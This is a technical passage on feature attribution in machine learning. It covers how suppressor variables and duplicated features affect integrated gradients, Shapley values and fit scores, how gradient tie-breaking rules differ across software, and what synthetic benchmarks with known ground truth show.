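The suppressor's share of R² depends on whether the coefficients stay fixed. When Wilming and colleagues keep the full model's weights and divide up the sum of weight times correlation, the suppressor gets exactly zero, as it does with the fit score above. When they use a separate model for each subset of features, it gets a negative share, −0.11 in the setting with 97% accuracy. The minus sign comes from the scaling, since a share of refitted R² cannot be negative. The two-feature model's weight vector is scaled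 to length 1, so its weight on x₁ is only 0.70, compared with 1 in the model with x₁ alone. This makes the fit seem to get worse when x₂ is added. With least-squares coefficients, adding x₂ to x₁ raises R² from 0.56 to 0.78, and the suppressor's share is +0.11.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, caution that the zero holds only for this example and a particular approximation. It does depend on keeping the coefficients, but for fit scores it holds in every least-squares regression, because the score is the coefficient times the correlation, which is zero whenever the correlation is zero. Suppressors in real data are rarely completely uncorrelated with the target, and Wilming and colleagues say they don't know what the right score would be for one that is slightly correlated. The number of rooms was one such suppressor, with a correlation of 0.1 and a fit score of −0.05.

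### False positive or correct answer

Wilming and colleagues judge the methods by a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, any non-zero score for x₂ is a mistake. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls such scores false positives.

The case for the definition is based on how people use scores. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient is diabetic, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best model corrects for the breakfast, so in its log-odds of diabetes (the logarithm of the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it), the coefficient is 0.4 for glucose and −0.16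 for carbohydrates. Relative to the average intake of 60, a patient who ate 100 gets a prediction score of −6.4 for carbohydrates. The score is negative because the breakfast accounts for part of the glucose reading, but a doctor could take it as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The doctor also cannot tell from the model and its scores whether x₂ is associated with low values of y or only cancels noise. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights have a different interpretation when the features are independent. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and y is their difference, then x₂ is associated with low values of y, but the model is still x₁ − x₂, and an input of (4, 3) still gets scores of 4 and −3.

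Janzing and colleagues argue instead that a score should describe only the program, which here computes x₁ − x₂. If we replace the 3 by 0 and leave x₁ alone, the output goes from 1 to 4, so −3 is exactly the effect of that input. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide the subtraction. Deletion tests, which check whether removing a high-scoring feature hurts performance, also support giving x₂ a nonzero score, because removing it raises the interference model's mean squared error from 0 to 9. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests, since the tests also reward methods for highlighting suppressors. But the tests are appropriate if the aim is to describe the program.

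The association standard also rules out features that are needed for prediction. If the target is 1 when two coin tosses differ and 0 when they match, each toss is independent of the target, but the two together determine it. Under the rule that only associated features can be important, both tosses would be unimportant. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use this function, known as XOR, as an example of prediction that requires several features at once. Martin and Haufe, who otherwise side with the critics of suppressor scores, agree that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Unlike XOR, their own example, the product of two coin tosses scored 0 or 1, doesn't show this, because the product is associated with each toss.

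### Changing an input and changing the world

The two sides agree on the facts of the example but differ over what it means for a model to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues show why the phrase is ambiguous. The output changes if someone edits the x₂ column and leaves x₁ alone, but it stays the same if the interference itself changes, because both readings then change together. Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a feature of the real object and the value fed into the program, and their argument concerns only the value.

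Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a vocabulary for this. They define five senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and class integrated gradients with the methods that address the functional one. The interference example gives these answers:

| Sense of relevance | Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the output depend on this input when the other is fixed? | Yes | Yes |
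| Marginal | Is the feature associated with y by itself? | Yes | No |
| Conditional | Does it add information about y once we know the other feature? | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based | Does the lowest achievable error rise without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Would changing it in the world change y? | No | No |

Only marginal association with y distinguishes the two features. The association between x₁ and y does not justify concluding that x₁ causes y, since x₁ is an effect of y.

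People often describe the dispute as a choice between the model and the data, following *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues. The paper compares two kinds of Shapley value. The first, which it calls true to the model, fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. For a linear model, it equals the prediction score with the mean as baseline. The second, which it calls true to the data, infers absent features from the present ones.

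An attribution that is true to the data in this sense still gives x₂ a nonzero score. If y and d are normally distributed with standard deviations 1 and 3, the best estimate of y is 0.4 from x₁ = 4 alone, 0 from x₂ = 3 alone and 1 from both. So x₂ adds nothing if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, +0.3. The score is now positive instead of −3 because the comparison is different. Someone who knows only that x₁ is 4 will suspect that most of it is interference and guess 0.4. Learning that the interference was 3, slightly less than expected, raises the guess to 1.

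Each kind of Shapley value has a known weakness. The data-based kind can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and the data-based values still gave body mass index credit. The model-based kind relies on unlikely inputs. Setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 4 implies that y is four standard deviations above its mean. A linear model behaves the same way on such an input as on any other, but a neural network may not have been trained on anything like it.

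Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on the assumptions one prefers. They are right about the arithmetic, because −3, 0.3 and 0 are all correct answers to different questions. The remaining disagreement is about which question people mean when they ask for an explanation, which depends on how they plan to use it.

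### Debugging, recourse and discovery

The prediction score is the right one for tracing an error through a program. If the interference sensor fails and returns 0, the prediction jumps by 3, and the score of −3 gives the size of that jump in advance. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses.

Debugging can also mean looking for shortcuts, such as recognising a photographer's watermark instead of the animal. A high score is weak evidence of a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy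 on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

Yet integrated gradients and four other methods gave the watermark high importance in all three groups of networks. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that region's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. This doesn't make the scores wrong about the output, because the watermark affected even networks that had never seen one, which did slightly worse on pictures with a watermark. But a user who sees the watermark highlighted cannot conclude that the network has learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their maps also don't show whether the watermark pushed towards "dog" or away from it.

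Mistakes in an audit for discrimination can do more harm. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove its influence from other features. Suppose that x₁ is a test result, y is ability, and d is a distortion of the test that reflects the attribute and that x₂ records. The model outputs y, which is independent of d, so it meets the fairness criterion of demographic parity, which Raskutti and colleagues express as independence between the prediction and the attribute. If an auditor sees a score of −3 for x₂ and deletes that feature, the remaining model can only rescale x₁. If d has three times the standard deviation of y, as before, the new output has a correlation of 0.95 with d.

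Recourse means advising people how to get a different decision. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loan data from LendingClub, an American lending company, and let hypothetical applicants set their highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time. Following the model-based scores reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the data-based ones. This was nearly certain in advance, because setting a feature to its mean in such a model changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's model-based score. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one input without moving the others, but lowering the interference in x₂ also changes x₁. Finally, as Haufe and colleagues stress, changing a suppressor or a symptom may alter the prediction without changing whether the person defaults.

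Chen and colleagues favour the data-based scores for scientific discovery, where the particular model hardly matters. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Ranking genes by the data-based scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by the model-based scores. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, also improved the model-based ranking. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the data-based scores took six hours to prepare.

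The simulated response was a sum of measured genes, so no gene was useful only for cancelling noise in another. The experiment therefore supports giving credit to correlated genes that the lasso left out, but it provides no evidence about suppressors. Both the data-based score of 0.3 for x₂ and the score of −3 would mislead a scientist searching for features related to y. The fit score, which is zero for x₂, or the plain correlation behind it would be a better first screen, though either would miss every pair of features that works like the two coins.

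## What copying a feature does to the ranking

Axiotis and colleagues also report that replicating a feature can change the order of the scores. Duplicates are common in real tables. For example, a temperature may appear in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the two columns become identical once standardised. An exact copy adds no information, so it can't improve the fit, but it can change the ranking in two ways. The copies may split the original's credit and fall below weaker features, or they may all score highly and push other features out of the top places.

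### Two copies with equal coefficients

Suppose two independent features, A and B, have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the target. Because they are independent, their coefficients equal their correlations. Their fit scores are 0.36 and 0.25, which add up to an R² of 0.61.

If we add an exact copy of A and retrain the model, only the sum of the two copies' coefficients affects the predictions, because the two columns always hold the same number. Every pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.6 therefore fits equally well. The minimum-norm solution is the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.3 and 0.3. Each copy still has a correlation of 0.6 with the target, so each scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. B still scores 0.25 and now ranks first.

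The copies together score 0.36, as A did alone. With t copies, each would score 0.36/t. Prediction scores shrink in the same way. Their root mean square was 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and is now 0.3 for each copy of A.

In the proof of their regression lemma, Axiotis and colleagues assume the minimum-norm solution by writing the coefficients with a pseudoinverse, which always gives that solution. Gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, also finds it if all the coefficients start at zero. The two copies have identical gradients, so each step changes their coefficients by the same amount.

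The copies still split the credit when the model is refitted for every subset of features. Either copy alone adds 0.36 to R², and both together add the same amount. A copy therefore adds 0.36 if it is included before the other and nothing if it is included after, so its Shapley value, which averages over all orderings, is again 0.18.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which copying one feature also changes the Shapley values of the others. Three features are fair coin tosses, and the target is true when the first is true and at least one of the other two is. The measure of fit is mutual information, the number of bits that a set of features reveals about the target. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the first feature and 0.15 for each of the others. When the first feature is copied three times, each of its four columns scores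 0.15, so its total drops to about 0.59, and the other two features rise to 0.18 each. They rise because they reveal more about the target once the first feature is known, and with more copies, one of them is more likely to come early in a random order.

Catav and colleagues give the example of a scientist who suspects that a mechanism causes a disease and measures many proteins related to it. If the measurements are highly correlated, each protein gets a low score, and the mechanism looks less important because the scientist studied it more thoroughly.

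### Unequal splits

In plain least squares, unequal coefficients for the two copies can fit just as well as equal ones. For example, 1.0 and −0.4 also add up to 0.6 and give exactly the same predictions on the data. The fit scores of the two identical columns are then 0.60 and −0.24, so one copy of A ranks first, B second and the other copy last.

The scores of the two copies of A must sum to 0.36, but the split between them isn't determined. Completeness holds for any split, because all the scores add up to 0.61 whichever pair the software returns. B ranks first only if both copies' coefficients lie between about 0.18 and 0.42. Otherwise, one copy of A ranks above B. Both copies can't rank above B, because each would need a score above 0.25 and their scores sum to only 0.36.

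The split between the two coefficients depends on software details unrelated to the data. Gradient descent changes both coefficients equally, so it preserves their initial difference. For example, starting values of 0.7 and −0.7 lead to 1.0 and −0.4. Correlated features can also swap places between training runs in more complicated models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) traces this in tree ensembles to the feature a tree happens to split on first.

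Both splits of the prediction scores are accurate, because the two models are different functions. On a row with A equal to 1, the copies score 1.0 and −0.4 in one model and 0.3 and 0.3 in the other. If a fault sets the first column to zero and leaves the second unchanged, the first model's prediction falls by 1.0 and the second model's by 0.3. The models' predictions don't differ on any row where the columns agree.

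### Penalties and near-duplicates

Ridge regression removes the ambiguity by penalising the sum of squared coefficients. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the coefficients are equal, so exact copies get equal coefficients. As the penalty approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum-norm solution.

A ridge penalty that isn't tiny also changes the total. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squared coefficients, added to the mean squared error, A alone gets a coefficient of 0.6/(1 + λ), and the coefficients of t copies add up to 0.6/(1 + λ/t). With λ = 1, A's coefficient is 0.3, and two copies get 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total. Copying a feature weakens the penalty on it because splitting the same total across more columns gives a smaller sum of squares. Ridge coefficients don't satisfy the normal equations, so the fit score is no longer coefficient times correlation,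 but we can still compute it by integrating the gradient. A scores 0.27 before copying, and its two copies score 0.16 each afterwards, or 0.32 in total. B scores 0.19 both before and after, so it still moves into first place.

The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values instead. That sum is 1.4 for the pair 1.0 and −0.4, but 0.6 for any non-negative pair that adds up to 0.6. The penalty therefore rules out opposite signs for exact copies, but it is the same for 0.3 and 0.3 as for 0.6 and 0. In practice, as with the correlated genes above, the lasso tends to keep just one feature. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) calls the choice "fairly arbitrary" and says that small changes in the training data can alter it. If the lasso keeps one copy of A and the penalty is small, that copy scores almost 0.36 and ranks above B, while the other scores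 zero.

The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties and gives identical features equal coefficients. If the coefficients were unequal, swapping them would give a second solution with the same predictions and penalty. Averaging the two solutions would keep the predictions and lower the penalty, so neither could have been the best. Even a very small ridge term is enough to make the coefficients equal. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that as this term shrinks to zero, the elastic net almost always approaches the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

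With near-duplicates, least squares has a unique but unstable solution. If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ, the sampling variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be for uncorrelated features. With ρ = 0.99, the factor is about 50. The variance of the coefficients' sum falls by about half, but the variance of their difference grows a hundredfold because the two features rarely differ much in the data.

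For example, suppose A and a near-duplicate with a correlation of 0.99 both have true coefficients of 0.3, and B is unchanged. With 100 rows, the standard error of each of their estimated coefficients is about 0.44, compared with 0.06 for the sum. In about half of such datasets, one of the two estimates is negative, and so is that feature's fit score, even though both features have a correlation of about 0.6 with the target. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 would shrink the difference between the two estimates to an eleventh of its size but reduce their sum by only 5%.

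### The redundancy lemma

Axiotis and colleagues make a more general claim about copies in their Lemma 4.4, which isn't limited to regression. They call features 1 to t redundant if the quantity to explain depends on their masks only through the largest one:

g(w₁, …, wₙ) = h(max{w₁, …, wₜ}, wₜ₊₁, …, wₙ)

One fully switched-on copy then works as well as all of them together. By the lemma, integrated gradients gives the t copies equal scores when it starts from a mask of all 0s. Axiotis and colleagues conclude that someone could replicate the top feature until its copies take all the top places and the other features go unnoticed.

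This conclusion needs an unstated condition. On the straight path all masks have the same value, so their maximum also has that value, however many copies there are. The function therefore takes the same values along the path as it did with one copy, and the other features keep their gradients and scores. If completeness holds, the scores of the t copies must add up to the original feature's score.

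If the original feature scores 0.80 and the only other feature scores 0.15, five copies score 0.16 each and rank in the first five places. Six copies score 0.133 each, so the other feature moves from last place to first. Copies can fill the top k places only if the original score is more than k times every other feature's score. A's score of 0.36 is less than twice B's 0.25, so no number of copies of A can fill the top two places.

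Both kinds of reordering can cause problems for someone who wants a short list of features. If the two features don't interact, their combined fit is 0.95. With five copies, keeping the top five features gives a fit of only 0.80, because all five are the same feature. With six copies, keeping only the top feature, the rival, gives 0.15, when any of the copies would have given 0.80. Keeping the top two of these gives the full 0.95, because the list contains the rival and one copy.

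The lemma doesn't cover the regression with two copies of A, because it assumes that the fit depends on the larger of the copies' masks. With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3, the fit depends on the sum of the masks. Switching on one copy raises the fit by 0.27, and switching on the other raises it by a further 0.09. Under the lemma's assumption, the gains would be 0.36 and 0. The copies are redundant in the data, but the trained model reaches its full fit only when both are on. They still score equally because their masks have the same effect on the fit.

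Refitted models come closer to the lemma's assumption, because a model trained on either copy alone does as well as one trained on both. A model with fixed parameters that takes the larger of two identical columns satisfies the assumption, provided the values aren't negative and the baseline is zero. If both columns hold −2, masks of 1 and 0.5 turn them into −2 and −1, so the model takes the value from the column with the smaller mask.

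### Ties along the path

The lemma itself also has a problem. The maximum of several numbers has no gradient where they are tied, and the copies' masks are tied along the whole straight path. Raising one mask slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, so the slope in that direction is 1. Lowering it slightly leaves the maximum unchanged because the other copies' masks still have the old value, so the slope in that direction is 0.

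Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the function max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), as an example in which integrated gradients does not exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this function is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane but nowhere on the line x₁ = x₂. Their proofs of completeness and of equal scores for interchangeable features require the function to be differentiable at almost every point of the path, so neither guarantee applies to the lemma's copies unless h ignores them altogether.

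Software still returns a number, which depends on its rule for ties. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, *torch.amax* divides the gradient evenly between tied entries, while *torch.max* along a single axis sends all of it to one entry. In the library PaddlePaddle, according to its documentation, *amax* also divides the gradient evenly, but *max* passes the full gradient to every tied entry. Estimating the slope numerically, by raising and lowering each mask slightly, gives 1/2 for every copy, however many there are.

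For the feature worth 0.80 with six copies and a rival worth 0.15, the rules give these results:

| Treatment of ties | Scores of the six copies | Sum of the copies' scores | Place of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the gradient evenly | 0.133 each | 0.80 | 1st |
| Send it all to one copy | 0.80 for one, 0 for the others | 0.80 | 2nd |
| Give every copy the full gradient | 0.80 each | 4.80 | 7th |
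| Estimate the slope numerically | 0.40 each | 2.40 | 7th |

Only dividing the gradient evenly among the copies gives them equal scores and preserves completeness. Sending the gradient to one copy contradicts the lemma. If every copy gets the full gradient, any number of copies can fill the top places, as Axiotis and colleagues concluded, but the scores no longer add up to the change in fit.

There are two good reasons to prefer the even division. The first is that it matches PyTorch's rule. Where a convex function has no gradient, PyTorch aims to use the minimum-norm subgradient. A subgradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. For a maximum with t tied entries, the subgradients are the lists of t non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the minimum-norm subgradient, which has the smallest sum of squares, gives each entry 1/t.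 The same reasoning gave the two copies of A equal coefficients. Giving every tied entry a weight of 1 doesn't produce a subgradient. The second reason is that smoothing gives the same answer. If we replace the maximum with a smooth approximation that treats all copies alike, integrated gradients is well defined and gives the copies equal shares, however close the approximation.

However, a program can follow PyTorch's rule at every step and still divide the credit unevenly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At zero, the subgradients of ReLU range from 0 to 1, and PyTorch's rule picks the smallest. So when x = y, x gets none of the gradient and y gets all of it. Two programs that compute the same function thus produce different scores, which integrated gradients is supposed to rule out.

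Scores can also change with the software version. *Evenly distribute output grad into all matching inputs for min/max/median* changed PyTorch's rule for *torch.max* over a whole array, so that tied entries share the gradient equally instead of the first one receiving all of it. A developer explains in the forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim* that *torch.max* along one axis still picks a single entry because it also returns that entry's position. The developer also concedes that max pooling, a common layer in image networks, departs from the minimum-norm rule, and sees little interest in fixing it.

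### Whether copies should score equally

The equal scores in Lemma 4.4 are a problem for Axiotis and colleagues because they want to find a small set of features, and a list full of copies is useless for that. They add that if the goal is to find all the relevant features, redundant ones should get equal scores.

Catav and colleagues make a similar distinction between a scientist and an engineer. A scientist who studies a disease would regard highly correlated genes as equally important, because they carry the same information about it. An engineer who examines a trained model cares only about the genes it uses. For the engineer, coefficients of 0.6 and 0 should lead to different scores, even if the two columns are identical. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sides with the scientist, arguing that an explanation shouldn't arbitrarily favour one of two redundant features.

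No method can score copies equally, make the scores add up to the total fit and leave a feature's score unchanged when it is copied. If A and its copy both scored 0.36 and B scored 0.25, the sum would be 0.97, but R² is only 0.61. Under the minimum-norm solution, A's score falls. A lasso that keeps one copy preserves its score, apart from shrinkage, but gives the other copy a score of zero.

Catav and colleagues drop the requirement that scores add up to the total. They score a feature by its largest marginal gain over all sets of other features, using refitted models or another measure of fit that never falls when a feature is added. They prove that duplicating a feature changes no scores. A and its copy would score 0.36 each and B 0.25. In the coin example, the first feature scores 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each, with or without copies. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley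 values, also questions why importance should be additive, especially when features interact. Without additivity, however, the scores are no longer shares of a total. In the house-price regression, area would score 0.64 and rooms 0.16, which add up to 0.80 although R² is 0.65.

Under this measure, copying a feature doesn't drop it below a weaker one, but the copies crowd out other features even more. Each copy of A keeps the full 0.36, so any number of copies would rank above B. This suits a scientist who wants every relevant protein near the top, but someone who can use only two features would get the same one twice.

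A short list needs a way to choose between the copies, and the data can't provide one if the copies are identical. In tests with near-duplicates, the method in *MCIR* (2026) kept more of the score on an original feature that the experimenters had designated in advance, whereas TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for decision trees, spread it over the copies. But according to the paper, the method can't tell identical copies apart without a tie-breaking rule or other outside information. Axiotis and colleagues fix one selected copy as present and score the rest again. Under the lemma's assumption, the other copies then score zero, so an arbitrary choice does no harm. Someone who doesn't need to choose can score the copies as a group, as *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) does with its own measure. For the two copies of A, the group's fit score is 0.36 under plain least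 squares, whether the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.3 or 1.0 and −0.4.

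## Experiments on synthetic data where the right answer is known

The earlier examples could be solved by hand, but nobody can derive the correct scores for a neural network with thousands of inputs. Researchers therefore generate the data themselves and decide in advance which features deserve credit. They then train a model, run the scoring methods and measure how closely the scores match those decisions. In some benchmarks for correlated features, a feature deserves credit if it is associated with the target, while in others its credit depends on what it contributed to the function that generated the target.

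### A linear benchmark with a suppressor

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. Each image is a sum of three parts:

image = λ₁ × signal × y + λ₂ × distractor × ρ + λ₃ × noise

The class y is −1 or 1, and ρ is a random number unrelated to it. The signal is a fixed pattern with one blob in the upper left corner and another, of opposite sign, in the lower left. The distractor is a fixed pattern with blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner contains the distractor but no signal, so it is a suppressor for the upper left, like the interference sensor in the earlier example. The noise is correlated across pixels.

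The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The signal weight λ₁ ranged from 0 to 0.08, and the distractor and noise shared the remaining weight equally. The models were logistic regressions trained on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest signal strength, they classified almost every image correctly.

A pixel counts as important if the signal pattern is nonzero there. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random scores would get 0.5. For methods that score one image at a time, the researchers also averaged the absolute scores over all validation images.

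Many popular methods did badly. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and records how much the model's performance drops. The four best methods use the covariance between pixels and the model's output, or a similar quantity, and they approached a perfect score at the highest signal strength.

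The benchmark didn't test integrated gradients, but it did test layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back towards the inputs. Under LRP's z-rule, each input's share is proportional to its weight times its value. In a single linear layer, these shares equal the integrated-gradients scores with a zero baseline, up to a factor common to all pixels. LRP did moderately well, but its average map gave the upper right corner, which has no signal, much more importance than the lower left, which has signal and no distractor. The benchmark also included SHAP, a family of Shapley methods, but used the version that infers absent features from present ones, so the SHAP results don't carry over to integrated gradients.

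The success of the covariance methods is less impressive than it looks. Gjølbye and colleagues note that the covariance between the features and the output of an ideal linear classifier is proportional to the difference between the two class means. This difference is a property of the data and is nearly the same as the list of important pixels. Two of the winning methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, score individual images, but their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image itself.

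The researchers varied the strength of the signal but not the correlation, so the results don't show how quickly the scores get worse as features become more correlated. They also took the absolute values of the scores, so the benchmark can't distinguish a suppressor with a score of −3 from one with a score of 3.

### Smoothed backgrounds and non-linear problems

The same group extended the test to neural networks. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each problem, with tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) on a noisy background. In the linear problem, a T-shape in one corner indicates one class and an L-shape in the opposite corner indicates the other. In the second problem, the shapes darken or lighten the background by multiplication. In the third, they appear anywhere in the image and at any right-angle rotation. The fourth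 is an XOR problem, in which both shapes appear in every image and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.

The background is white noise with independent pixels, white noise smoothed by a filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, or a photograph. Smoothing correlates each pixel under a shape with the pixels around it. Those neighbours then help to estimate the background under the shape, which makes them suppressors. The effect is visible in the linear classifier's accuracy, which was 100% on images with a smoothed background and about 90% on those with white noise, even though the smoothed images had a weaker signal.

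Clark, Wilming and Haufe ran 16 methods, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline, on logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network. Their measures included the share of total absolute importance that falls on the shapes and how far the importance would have to move to match the correct map. Scores were worse with smoothed backgrounds than with white noise in most settings, and no method was best overall. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which marks edges without using any model, beat nearly all the methods on the XOR and moving-shapes problems.

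However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the researchers chose the signal strength separately for each background to reach 80% accuracy. The drop was largest for moving shapes, whose weight was 0.575 against white noise and 0.375 against the smoothed background. The ratio of shape weight to background weight fell from 1.35 to 0.60, so some of the drop could come from fainter shapes. Only the XOR problem used the same weight, 0.1, on both backgrounds.

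Edges may also explain some of the results. In the watermark experiment with cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues found that the scoring methods behaved much like edge filters. The methods also gave the watermark far less importance when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers rather than large ones. We would expect this from the formula for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because a white pixel encoded as 0 is at its baseline and scores zero, however strongly the network responds to it.

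Gjølbye and colleagues used the tetromino images to test PatternLocal, their own non-linear version of the covariance approach, and it clearly beat integrated gradients on the XOR problem and on moving shapes. They also used brain scans with three to five artificial lesions, where the network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. There the ranking was different:

| Method | Distance from the correct map | Share of importance outside the lesions |
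|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 95.6% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% |

Integrated gradients was the best of the nine methods on both measures, though only about a tenth of its importance fell on the lesions. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches of the image instead of pixels, which limited their precision. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only patches with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the smallest distance. They call this comparison more realistic, but PatternLocal's advantage on the scans depends on the cutoff.

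The tuning also favoured PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings to bring its maps as close as possible to the correct ones on a separate set of images, which users cannot do in practice because they have no correct maps. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, while integrated gradients had only the number of steps and the rule for approximating the integral, neither of which should matter much once the approximation is accurate.

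### Ocean temperatures with adjustable correlation

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, varied the strength of the correlation between input features. Their inputs were artificial maps of sea surface temperature, measured as departures from average, on a coarse grid with 460 ocean cells. They drew the maps from a normal distribution with the correlations found in the real ocean. To strengthen these correlations, they mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of all ones, then mixed the result again with a larger weight on the ones, and so on for nine datasets. By the formula printed in the paper, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real ocean have a correlation of 0.10 in the first dataset, 0.85 in the fifth, 0.94 in the sixth and 0.9996 in the last.

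The target is a sum with one term per cell:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀)

Each C is a randomly generated function made of straight segments. Because a cell affects only its own term, its true contribution is the value of that term. Integrated gradients gives the same value when applied to the generating function, provided the baseline is zero and each term is zero there. So in this benchmark, integrated gradients, if computed accurately, can give a wrong answer only if the trained network differs from the generating function.

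Krell and colleagues trained 360 networks, ten for each combination of the nine correlation levels and four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps. The ten networks in each group differed only in their random starting weights. For 100 unseen inputs, they compared the score maps with the true contributions and with one another, using the correlation across cells. They computed the scores with SHAP and input × gradient, which multiplies each input by the gradient at that input. They didn't run integrated gradients because its results were identical or nearly identical to those of input × gradient in the earlier benchmark that they built on.

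With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the truth. The average rose at first, perhaps because more uniform maps made the task easier to learn. But agreement also varied more between maps, with a sharp jump at the sixth dataset, so it was very close for some maps and poor for others. With a million training maps, agreement was close to perfect at every level of correlation.

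The spread could arise because the methods describe the networks less accurately when features are correlated, or because the networks learn different functions. To find out which, Krell and colleagues set 50 random cells to zero, recorded the change in the network's output and compared it with the sum of those cells' scores. Over 30 such trials per map, the match hardly depended on the correlation between cells, so most of the variation must come from the networks. The duplicated feature was a small example of this, since its coefficient could be split in many ways.

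Agreement between networks also rose roughly in line with agreement with the truth. Krell and colleagues suggest treating low agreement between networks as a warning sign on real data, where the truth is unknown. This is reasonable, but high agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are correct. Suppose the target is 0.6x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁. Linear models whose weights start at zero all split the coefficient into 0.3 and 0.3, so their scores agree perfectly but differ from those of the generating function, in which x₂ has no effect.

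The benchmark covers a narrow range of problems. The target contains no noise, and its terms don't interact. Krell and colleagues also raised all the correlations together, which preserves much of the original structure. They note that strengthening the correlation between particular regions might have a different effect. They used only fully connected networks and would like to repeat the test with convolutional networks, which are common for images.

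### Adding up scores over neighbouring cells

If networks divide the credit among neighbouring cells differently, the total for a neighbourhood should vary less than the individual scores. Krell and colleagues tested this with SHAP on square blocks of up to 8 by 8 cells. Even 2 by 2 blocks agreed substantially better with the truth than single cells did, and the improvement tended to be larger for the more correlated datasets. Much of the disagreement had therefore been between close neighbours.

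They computed the block scores in two ways, by treating each block as a single feature and by adding up the scores of its cells. The results were nearly identical, which they take as further evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate. But this test is weak here, because when a function is a sum of separate terms, a block's Shapley value always equals the sum of its cells' values. A network that had learned the target well would therefore give matching results whether or not correlation causes problems elsewhere.

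When features interact, the two ways can give different results. Krell had already seen this with FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog from three-dimensional weather data. Its explanations depended heavily on how he and his co-workers grouped the inputs. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* therefore recommends comparing several groupings.

Integrated gradients avoids one part of this problem, because a block's score is always the sum of its cells' scores, whether or not the cells interact. Giving a block a single mask entry makes all its cells move together, and they already do so on the straight path. The choice of blocks still matters, since a large positive score and a large negative score cancel if they fall in the same block.

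### A tabular benchmark without added correlation

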